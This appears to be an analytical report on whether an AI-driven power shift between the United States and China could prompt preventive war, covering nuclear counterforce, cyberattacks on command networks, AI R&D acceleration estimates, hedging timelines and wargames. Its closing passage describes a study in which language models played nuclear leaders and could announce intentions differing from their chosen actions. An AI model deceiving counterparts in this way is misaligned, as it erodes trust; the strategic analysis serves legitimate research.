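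Selection can also make preventive war look rarer than it is. A state that attacks early and cripples its rival may never lose its rank, and so never appear on a list of declining powers. The threat of attack can have the same effect without any fighting if it makes rising states hold back, as Debs and Monteiro argue and Chadefaux suspects. A researcher who compares power shifts with wars would then find neither a shift nor a war, even though the preventive motive changed how the rising state behaved.

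Evidence of that restraint would be in the rising state's papers, but Levy notes that most case studies focus on the possible attacker and neglect how its rival saw the danger. Evidence is also missing in a current crisis, so an assessor who knows of no proposal to attack should ask whether one would have become visible. War plans, staff exercises and requests to use an ally's bases leave more traces than a conversation between a leader and a few advisers, so finding none of them is better evidence that a state is not preparing to attack than its leaders' silence is.

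## Estimating the size and speed of an AI-driven shift

No great power has yet fallen behind because a rival had better AI, so the historical record gives only a starting estimate of the danger. An assessor also has to consider what kind of power AI would add, how fast AI is improving, and how much of this a rival could see. The United States has the strongest models today and China is its closest competitor, so China is more likely to be the declining state, although their positions could reverse.

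### What kind of power AI would add

AI could speed up a state's economic growth, improve its conventional forces, or let it destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could retaliate. The table applies illustrative figures for each possibility to the nuclear example, where attacking now is worth 0.20 to the declining state.

| What AI gives the rival | Rival's chance of winning later | Share of the stakes a later war destroys | What the rival could expect from war | What is left for the declining state |
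|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Faster economic growth | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Much better conventional forces | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| The ability to disarm its rival | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Attacking is better for the declining state than waiting only if the rival would gain the ability to disarm it, because only that would greatly reduce the rival's own losses in a later war. With the rival's chance of winning at 0.95, attacking is better only if the rival expects a later war to destroy less than about 0.16. To reach that threshold, AI would have to remove roughly three-quarters of the damage the rival now expects.

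In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, make the same point about Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. But the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most, because Russia can threaten steps that risk nuclear war.

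Economic and conventional superiority would matter more against a government that usually backs down. If the rising state dictated terms, better conventional forces alone would leave the declining state with 0.02. Growth also pays for weapons, and AI might make growth very fast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that procurement and production would still slow down even brilliant ideas.

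### The case that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

The argument of Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, concerns cost. It has four steps:

1. A disarming strike is physically possible, but the attacker would need to find every submarine and mobile launcher, destroy every silo and stop any missiles that survived. Doing all this has always cost too much.
2. By the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the design, engineering and paperwork behind military hardware and cut its cost about tenfold.
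3. A state with a large AI lead could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.
4. A state without such AI would still pay the old prices for new missiles and submarines, so it could not keep up.

Pimpale measures the contest by the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to cancel out a weapon with what the other side spends to add it. If a missile costs $1 million, missile defence is a losing strategy when the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, and a winning one when the interceptor costs $100,000.

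But getting from $10 million to $100,000 takes a hundredfold saving. A tenfold saving would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even that looks ambitious, judging by the accounts Pimpale uses from two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by about half to just over two-thirds. To reach a tenfold saving, the companies would also have to cut production costs to between a fifth and a third of today's level.

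Pimpale expects some of this because production also includes much engineering work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price pays for research and testing. Pimpale expects larger savings on military equipment, which requires staff with security clearances and more paperwork. A very rich state could also accept a poor cost-exchange ratio, since its rival has a limited number of missiles.

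Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. By comparison, the United States now has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. The study estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years after gaining it to become able to carry out the strike.

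According to the study, a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind, because most launchers are then in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order retaliation. A state that feared such an attack could disperse its forces, which would make the attack much harder.

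### The case that near-certainty is out of reach

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. They consider three ways to defeat a second-strike capability: destroying all of the rival's weapons, cutting the communications that would carry the order to retaliate, and building missile defences good enough to stop what survives.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But seawater blocks most radar and other electromagnetic signals, and the ocean is huge and noisy. An attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, since a single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

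Mobile launchers are more exposed because AI is good at finding patterns in satellite images. But a state can use cheap countermeasures, such as covering roads with netting, building decoys, or driving its launchers faster so the attacker must search a larger area. Fearon also expects countermeasures to protect a state's ability to retaliate, even against much better AI.

The summary of *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026) describes cyberattack as perhaps the most plausible way AI could undermine deterrence. An attack on communications could delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy more launchers. But nobody can test such an attack on the real network without risking an accidental nuclear war, or rehearse a disarming strike on the real target, so leaders would have to stake their country on a system that had never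 been used for real.

### Where the two cases disagree

The two arguments are closer than their conclusions suggest. Pimpale agrees that current forces could not carry out a disarming strike, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that fast AI progress could create temporary vulnerabilities. They disagree most about missile defence, how quickly the weaker state can adapt, and how sure an attacker would have to be before striking.

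Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that destroying 95 percent of an arsenal would still leave the attacker open to unacceptable damage. Pimpale relies on missile defence to deal with the surviving warheads. The table shows what this would require against a state with 600 warheads, assuming each survivor has the same, independent chance of getting through.

| Share destroyed by the first strike | Share of survivors that defences stop | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
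|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | 30 | certain |
| 95% | 90% | 3 | 96% |
| 95% | 99% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 47% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 6% |

A real defence would be less predictable. A decoy that fooled one interceptor might fool hundreds, so a system that had stopped 99 percent of test missiles could still fail badly in its first war.

The confidence an attacker needs depends on how much it would lose if the attack failed. In the nuclear example, a failed disarming strike still leaves the attacking rival with an expected payoff of 0.38, so war is better for it than an even split if the strike has more than about a 23 percent chance of working. If the rival lost ten times the value of everything in dispute to retaliation, the strike would need about a 96 percent chance. Leaders who valued their cities that highly would behave much as Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect, and would also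 be very reluctant to start a preventive war against a nuclear-armed state.

An attacker might not need to strike. Pimpale describes a public build-up that convinces the weaker state it would lose, so it gives way without a fight. A president who would never order a strike could still benefit from the rival's fear of one. So the restraint of American leaders during the US nuclear monopoly, which Winter-Levy cites, is only partly reassuring to a declining state.

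The disagreement about adaptation is harder to settle. Pimpale thinks a state with better AI could defeat each new countermeasure faster than its rival could produce the next. Winter-Levy stresses that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, especially when a mistake could mean nuclear retaliation. Netting and decoys need no advanced AI, so the weaker state can probably keep some ability to retaliate if it starts early. Its position is much weaker if it starts late, when its rival is already building.

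### How fast AI is improving

The best evidence of acceleration comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic, a leading American AI company, and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

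METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

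In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's progress, although AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code. By late November, the laboratory's new chief was crediting the recovery of its Gemini models to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026).

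These findings can all be true. AI may have helped Anthropic more than Google, or Google may have benefited only after it collected the figures for its report. The head of a lab also has reasons to describe its methods favorably. The evidence supports an acceleration in at least one leading company, but the size of that acceleration is uncertain, and most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

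Suppose a programme to develop a submarine detector would take ten years, six for design and four for testing and construction. If AI made the design work ten times faster and changed nothing else, the programme would still take 4.6 years. Pimpale acknowledges that physical experiments eventually hold up research, however capable the AI becomes.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

China's best public models are only months behind the best public models in the world. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies offer to the public but keep on their own computers. For each open-weight model, he finds when a closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

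The gap was 64 days when Kimi's developer released the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day each day because no better downloadable model appeared, so an assessor will measure a larger gap just before a major release than just after one.

Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind. Pimpale puts the overall American lead over China at about seven months.

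A lead of a few months matters little if the weapon takes years to build. Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead in AI and uses a new system to develop a weapon over three years. China would have an equally capable system after seven months and could use it to develop countermeasures for the remaining 29 months, although it might lack the chips to run as many copies.

The danger grows if the leader accelerates and the follower does not. The table assumes an initial lead of seven months and shows how long the follower would need to reach the position the leader holds two years later. A pace of 1 is the rate before the acceleration.

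| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Lead after two years (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 17 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 29 |

A lead of 29 months would fall within the two to five years Pimpale gives for building the forces. So far, the follower seems to have kept up. If Anthropic has doubled its pace since late 2025 and downloadable models have stayed about four months behind, the developers of those models have probably sped up too. But each month of lag now covers more progress, so the gap in ability can grow even while the gap in months stays the same.

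Pimpale suspects that laboratories stay close in capability largely because researchers change employers and take secrets with them. A government that protected those secrets as a matter of national security might stop the leaks and widen its lead. The lead could also grow because a stronger AI would do more to improve its successor. But over a long contest, China's industrial strength could help it build more chips, power more data centres and perhaps take the lead.

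Software can turn a short lead in AI into a military advantage much sooner than new hardware can. A state that already has years of satellite images and intercepted signals could use a better model to search them for missile launchers within weeks. It could also use the model to look for flaws in a rival's command networks. These uses need no new satellites or interceptors, so a six-month lead might be enough to create a brief advantage. But leaders might not trust an untested system enough to exploit that advantage.

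### Why AI power is hard to count

Satellites can photograph missile silos, and experts can estimate a missile's range and how many warheads it carries. But a data centre looks much the same whether it is used to answer customers' questions or design weapons. The military value of an AI model depends on how it performs on tasks it may never have been tested on, how many copies a state can run and how well its armed forces use the results.

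Public tests are a poor substitute for a count. In October 2026, Epoch AI published reviews of four benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. It verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to reach a verdict on four more. Expert opinion can also go out of date quickly. According to DeepTech, the research firm SemiAnalysis said in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. By 23 October, Gemini was closer to the frontier on Epoch AI's index than at any time since February.

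Leading laboratories also have unreleased models. They need time to test a new model and build safeguards, and they may find it too expensive to offer widely or more valuable for their own research. Raschka warns that companies' private models may have reached a given score before their public models did. If American laboratories' private models were three months ahead of their public ones and Chinese laboratories' were one month ahead, a public gap of three months would mean an actual gap of five. If those leads were reversed, the actual gap would be one month.

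Even invited outsiders struggle to judge these models, and a foreign intelligence agency would normally have much less information. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, and Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated purpose was to avoid helping other developers. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

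This secrecy is weak evidence of a military plan, since a company with no such plan would also hide its methods from competitors. But the secrecy prevents the company's government from proving that no plan exists. A rival government may then attack on suspicion, as Debs and Monteiro think the United States did in Iraq.

How suspicious a declining state should remain after seeing no warning signs depends on what its rival would need to gain an advantage. Suppose the state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is close to being able to disarm it. If the rival needed large fleets of satellites and interceptors, the state might expect to notice them nine times in ten, so seeing nothing should lower its estimate to about 2 percent. If the advantage depended mainly on software, the state might notice only three times in ten, and seeing nothing should lower its estimate only to about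 15 percent.

Large construction projects are the most useful signs to watch. Winter-Levy expects that other states would see a rival filling the sea with sensors or building a vast missile defence and would have time to respond. Pimpale points out that an attacker might disguise some of the work, for example by presenting orbiting nuclear weapons as data centres. Such a deception would have to be large and lasting, and a single spy could expose it.

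### Whether leaders would go to war over AI

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. They may be unable to stop a rival's programme, since cyberattacks might not be enough and the two leading AI countries have nuclear weapons. A government also seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless.

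Disbelief gives weaker protection than the others because it can disappear quickly. American leaders already describe AI as a contest for supremacy. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk*, Chinese leaders do not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they came to believe the American claims after years of discounting them, they would have a stronger motive to attack and less time to protect themselves.

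A clear sign that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could overcome the other doubts. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They would probably consider sabotage first, since it carries less risk than an open attack.

Uncertainty can also make war more likely if each side overestimates its own position. Two governments that cannot measure AI power may both expect to win, particularly if one has broken into the other's networks undetected.

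An AI-driven shift in power could lead to war over Taiwan without an attack on either great power's homeland. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. China might see a blockade or invasion as a way to slow American AI while pursuing its much older aim of controlling the island. An assessor who watched only for threats to data centres in the United States could miss that danger.

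## Deciding whether survivability measures can be ready in time

A state that fears a rival's AI-enabled forces can protect its own forces in many ways, but most of these measures give no protection until they are complete. An assessor therefore has to compare the time each measure takes with the time left before the rival could disarm the state.

### The countermeasures Fearon expects

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the outcome, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the prize. North Korea has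 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

AI would change this only if it gave a state a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon expects the threatened state to respond in several ways, many of which need no advanced AI:

- It can cut its command systems off from outside networks. For orders that must travel by radio, it could combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes.
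- It can give the attacker more to find by adding decoys, hiding bombers or keeping them in the air. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could even move missile submarines into large lakes, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.
- It can act at random. AI cannot predict a general's plan of attack if the general chooses it by tossing a coin in private.
- It can add delivery routes that missile defences do not cover. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo without a crew, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

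Fearon admits that some imaginable AI powers would defeat all of these measures. If AI could brainwash a country's leaders, he is not sure what anyone could do, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five worst problems. He thinks policy becomes impossible to discuss if people assume AI could have any ability that physics allows, because no measure could protect against such an AI.

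### Why nobody could test a disarming strike

A disarming strike would need thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people to work as planned on the same day, and nobody could rehearse it on the real target. If it had a thousand independent steps that all had to succeed, and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the strike would succeed 37 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if each step worked 99.99 percent of the time. Planners would need thousands of realistic trials of every step to tell these cases apart. Spare missiles and sensors would make some failures harmless, but they would also add parts that had never worked together in a war.

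Fearon doubts that AI-run simulations could fill the gap, because they would rest on assumptions about the target and there are no past disarming strikes to check them against. A leader could not tell whether a better-looking forecast was more accurate or more misleading. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, goes further, arguing that no computer could solve the problem of combining the sensor data.

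Cyberattacks add another reason for doubt, because a state that suspects a rival has broken into its networks cannot be confident that any complicated operation will work. Fearon thinks this worry could be a mild force for peace if both sides share it. But if only one side can find and remove its rival's intrusions, that side could gain a large advantage in conventional operations, at least for a while.

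The defender cannot stage a real disarming strike on itself either. But it can test many parts of one, for example by having its navy hunt its own submarines or by cutting communication links during an exercise. It can therefore learn more about its hedge than the attacker can about the strike.

### Countermeasures that bring new dangers

Fearon warns that AI may drive "costly or dangerous changes in posture and control mechanisms" as states take these measures to restore their ability to retaliate. For instance, if a rival might take over the link to a missile in flight, crews could program the missile before launch and do without the link. Fearon compares this to *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which nobody can stop an automatic nuclear response.

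The countermeasures a state can improvise fastest are often among the most dangerous. Smuggling a weapon into a rival's port may be quicker than building a submarine, but it is also more alarming. A drone that waits on the seabed without contact cannot receive an order to stand down. Safer measures often take longer, so a state that starts late may have only the dangerous ones left.

### RAND's Rideout strategy

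In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a policy that would start early. They argue that an all-out race is dangerous for the United States because it rests on the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the country to prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders.

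The strategy hedges in two main ways. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less, and would develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as those forces change. Resilience matters most while the United States is ahead and has to worry about sabotage, and countermeasures matter most if it falls behind.

An American Rideout would make a preventive attack by China less likely to succeed, but it would not by itself remove China's motive, because China would still fear what the United States might do with its lead. China would see an attack as unnecessary only if it had protective measures of its own.

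*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a critique from an anonymous blog, says the strategy calls for a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up work on countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous uses of AI abroad. The critique finds this inconsistent because RAND doubts that a state could tell when a rival was about to reach AGI, yet the strategy relies on noticing new military uses of AI early enough to counter them.

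The contradiction is less serious for large hardware, which is hard to hide, than for software. A state that starts a countermeasure only after noticing the threat also loses the time before it noticed. If a rival needs two years to deploy a weapon and the countermeasure takes eighteen months, the state has to notice within the first six months.

The *Analytical Evaluation Report* also questions RAND's claim that Rideout would be relatively cheap, because hardening and dispersal could slow AI development. Even if they do, a hedge that is certain to work is worth having in the nuclear example at any cost below 0.42 of the stakes. A hedge might therefore still be worthwhile at twice its budget, provided it is in place before the shift.

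### A shift too fast to ride out

AI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself. If each system helped to build a better one within weeks, a rival's abilities could grow faster than any government could dig tunnels or train crews. Riding out the transition might then "merely postpone strategic irrelevance", as the *Analytical Evaluation Report* puts it. This objection applies to Fearon's countermeasures as well as RAND's strategy.

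Whether survivability measures can be ready in time depends partly on how long the attacker takes, since it also has to build what it would use. Fearon expects delays between the ideas an AI system produces and their military use, because factories, production and training all take time. Even Pimpale's more worrying forecast allows two to five years for this work.

This delay can make a slow hedge worthwhile. With an average wait of one year, the three-year hedge described earlier had a 5 percent chance of being ready in time. If that one-year average covered only the wait for the AI breakthrough, and the rival then needed two more years to build its weapons, the chance would rise to 37 percent, above the 29 percent needed for hedging to beat an attack.

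The case that survivability measures can be ready in time is weaker if the rival's advantage comes from software, because the rival could attack command networks without building anything large. Disconnecting those networks from outside networks would help, and a state could do much of that work before knowing exactly what the rival's AI could do. But a state that had put off the work might have no time left to do it.

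A fast-improving rival could also defeat each countermeasure soon after it appeared. Suppose a state prepares one countermeasure at a time, and each takes twelve months to prepare and protects the state's forces for eight. The state is then protected for eight months in every twelve. If the rival's AI cuts that protection to three months, the state is exposed for nine months in every twelve. Even eight months of protection is less safe than it seems, because a rival that can see when the protection lapses will wait until then to attack. The state could avoid gaps by preparing several countermeasures at once, but that would cost more.

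The collection by Kreps and colleagues also contains a disagreement about whether a faster race to AGI is bad for stability. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states know little about each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous because it encourages states and companies to neglect safety and security. The effect on preventive war depends partly on what the declining state has already built. A state with finished defences might benefit if the uncertainty ended quickly, but one that has just begun to build them needs time to finish.

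### How long protective measures take

Governments have completed some protective measures in days and spent decades on others. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Air Force was able to scatter its B-47 bombers over about thirty civilian and military airfields within days because it already had the aircraft, the crews and a plan. Keeping a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes had been much harder, and took the Air Force from October 1957 to May 1960 to achieve.

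The Soviet deployment that caused the Cuban missile crisis took months. Soviet leaders decided in May 1962 to put missiles in Cuba, and some were close to ready when American aircraft photographed them in October. Historians disagree about how much Moscow wanted to protect Cuba and how much it wanted to make up for its shortage of long-range missiles. As a way to remedy nuclear inferiority, the deployment was fast, but it nearly ended in disaster.

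New bases and submarines usually take years to build. China built about 300 missile silos in roughly two years, by the Pentagon's estimate, although filling them took longer. The US Navy received approval for its Polaris missile in December 1956 and sent the first Polaris submarine on patrol in November 1960. Britain agreed to buy Polaris in April 1963 and began its first patrol in June 1968, even though it did not have to design the missile. Russia's Poseidon took longer still. President Putin announced it in 2018, sixteen years after the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences.

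In the running example, the shift is equally likely to arrive in any month. A measure that takes half a year then has a 0.78 chance of being ready if the average wait is two years, but only a 0.14 chance if the average wait is three months. The table applies the same formula to the historical cases:

| Measure | Time taken | Chance of being ready if the shift is expected in two years | Chance if it is expected in three months |
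|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering existing bombers (United States, 1962) | About a week | 99% | 93% |
| Sending missiles to an ally (Soviet Union, 1962) | About 5 months | 81% | 19% |
| New silos (China, 2020–22) | About 2 years | 37% | Under 1% |
| A third of bombers on alert (United States, 1957–60) | 2 years 7 months | 27% | Under 1% |
| First missile submarine (United States, 1956–60) | 3 years 11 months | 14% | Under 1% |
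| First Polaris submarine (Britain, 1963–68) | 5 years 2 months | 8% | Under 1% |

A hedge that costs 0.05 and is certain to work once finished is still better than attacking if it takes no more than about 1.2 times the average wait for the shift. A state therefore has almost two and a half years to finish the hedge if it expects the shift in two years, but less than four months if it expects the shift in three months. A state that expects the shift within months would have to rely mostly on forces it already has.

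These times are for whole projects, but some projects give partial protection much earlier. Suppose a four-year programme would protect the state completely when finished, and the shift is expected in two years. If the programme gives no protection until the end, the state has a 14 percent chance of being protected when the shift arrives. If each year's work adds 25 percentage points to the chance that retaliation survives, the overall chance rises to 33 percent. That makes the programme slightly better than an attack instead of clearly worse, so an assessor should ask when the first useful part will be ready as well as when the whole project will be finished.

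The examples come from governments that treated the work as urgent. Fearon notes that a state's speed of response depends on its politics and organisations. A legislature that delays funding for a year can harm the hedge as much as an engineering problem can.

### The time an attack takes to prepare

Attacks also take time to prepare. The Israeli cabinet approved the raid on Osirak in October 1980, and it took place in June 1981. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait spent more than five months assembling its forces. Ukraine needed over eighteen months to prepare the June 2025 operation in which it smuggled drones into Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields.

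A state that has to prepare an attack may therefore be overtaken before it can attack. The table compares a hedge that takes half a year with two attacks, one that the state can launch today and one that takes half a year to prepare. The shift is certain to come, the hedge reduces the state's payoff by 0.05, and a state overtaken before it is ready gets about 0.10.

| Average wait for the shift | Value of hedging | Value of an attack that is ready now | Value of an attack that takes half a year to prepare |
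|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 year | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 6 months | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 3 months | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

With an average wait of three months, an attack that is ready now is clearly better than hedging, but one that takes half a year to prepare is slightly worse. In general, for hedging to be the better choice, the hedge needs about a 29 percent chance of being ready in time if the state can attack at once, but only about 12 percent if the hedge and the attack take equally long.

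A very short warning is therefore most dangerous when a state has a usable plan of attack but no usable hedge. A government that keeps its strike plans up to date but postpones shelters and submarines puts itself in that position. If its leaders learned that the shift was months away, an attack might be the only course they could finish in time.

A state could also prepare an attack and a hedge together and choose between them later, but a rival that notices the attack preparations may strike first or speed up its own programme. Preparations for covert sabotage may be less visible, although placing agents and gaining access to the rival's networks can take years.

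### What forecasters expect

Burdette and Demelash find that the absolute probability of preventive war over AI is low. They examined three scenarios and concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Their revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks, which include strikes smaller than a war.

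The finding about monopolies makes sense because a state with a monopoly will decline if a rival is catching up, and it may be able to attack with little harm to itself while its advantage lasts. If a leading state in the nuclear example could already disarm its rival, it could expect about 0.90 from attacking. Once the rival caught up and war again became as destructive as today, the leader could keep at most 0.80 in peace. It would therefore prefer to attack if it was more than about 80 percent sure that its strike would work. If it expected only an even split later, the earlier threshold of 23 percent would apply.

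A monopoly on AGI might not give a state this ability, however. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, argues that the first state to build AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. Even the American nuclear monopoly did not lead to an attack on the Soviet Union. But CNAS also wants American officials to run an exercise on whether, when and how to halt a Chinese AGI programme. An assessor should therefore watch the leading state as well as the follower, and ask whether the follower's laboratories and data centres could survive an attack.

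Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect a race to superintelligence to create a serious risk of war between great powers. Their argument starts from the beliefs of those who want the United States to race:

1. Racing makes sense only if the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, including over a rival's nuclear deterrent.
2. If states understand this, they will see a rival's project as a threat to their survival.
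3. They would not want an all-out nuclear war, but might expect to contain a limited attack on data centres or chip factories.
4. They would have to attack before the project succeeded, because afterwards they could no longer deter its owner.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could race to superintelligence without a large risk of war, each with a problem. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The project might stay secret, but its energy, chips and staff would probably reveal it. Rivals might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Tight security increases the risk of attack, because a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to attack, and a project concentrated behind strong defences is easier to hit.

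Hedging would be a fourth way, but the first assumption largely rules it out. If rivals could still retaliate against the first state to build superintelligence, its advantage would not be decisive. Katzke and Futerman also say the advantage would have to appear very quickly, because other states could keep pace with a gradual improvement. Their argument therefore describes what happens when hedges fail or come too late, and they do not claim to have shown that this will happen. It is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate, which does not assume a decisive advantage.

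Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint if each were confident that the other was holding back. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also consider mutual restraint the rational choice for the US and China. Restraint could give states more time to complete slow hedges, although reassuring each other is also difficult.

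In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates that a country that alone developed superintelligence would be more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Because no outside power could then make that country keep its earlier promises, he thinks a rival would have a strong self-interested reason to attack first. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10 percent, because the new weapons would not reliably defeat a second-strike capability. Another reader expected AI to look like an ordinary commercial product whose military uses grew too gradually to alarm anyone.

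In the nuclear example, an unhedged state should attack only if it is more than about 85 percent sure of the shift. A figure just over 50 percent would not justify an attack, and the overall chance is lower because the rival might never develop superintelligence alone. But if war today would destroy only 0.2 of the stakes, the threshold falls to about 40 percent, and Delaney's figure could justify an attack. The reader's figure would not justify one in either case. The disagreement therefore matters most for a state that thinks it could win now with little destruction.

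### Exercises with people

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that tested how officials might react to news of a fast AI programme. Participants advised an American president and first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it said represented AGI.

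The participants' advice depended on what they thought AGI was and how much time they had. Those who expected AGI to give the first state to build it a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those most worried about falling behind China favoured countering China's progress or speeding up American progress. Those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

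This supports the view that beliefs about timing can push governments towards riskier choices. But six runs are too few to show how often a real government would make such a choice, and the choices of American participants are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. The exercise also told participants they had exactly twelve months to prepare, so they knew that a measure taking six months would be ready in time and one taking two years would not. Real leaders would have to guess how long they had.

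In another game, teams play governments and technology companies in a race to develop AI. Katzke and Futerman cite it as evidence that governments in second place regularly end up in direct military conflict. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports more cautiously that governments falling behind "sometimes resort to military action" to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. "Regularly" and "sometimes" suggest different frequencies, but neither gives a probability. The game is also limited as evidence because players know that nobody will die if they attack.

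Such games are more useful for learning why people act. According to War on the Rocks, their data is fundamentally human because players bring professional habits, attitudes to risk and ways of interpreting events that an interview might never reveal. An assessor can ask a player which piece of news made waiting seem impossible, then look for similar news in a real crisis.

### Simulations with language models

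*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) replaced the human players with three language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, from options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

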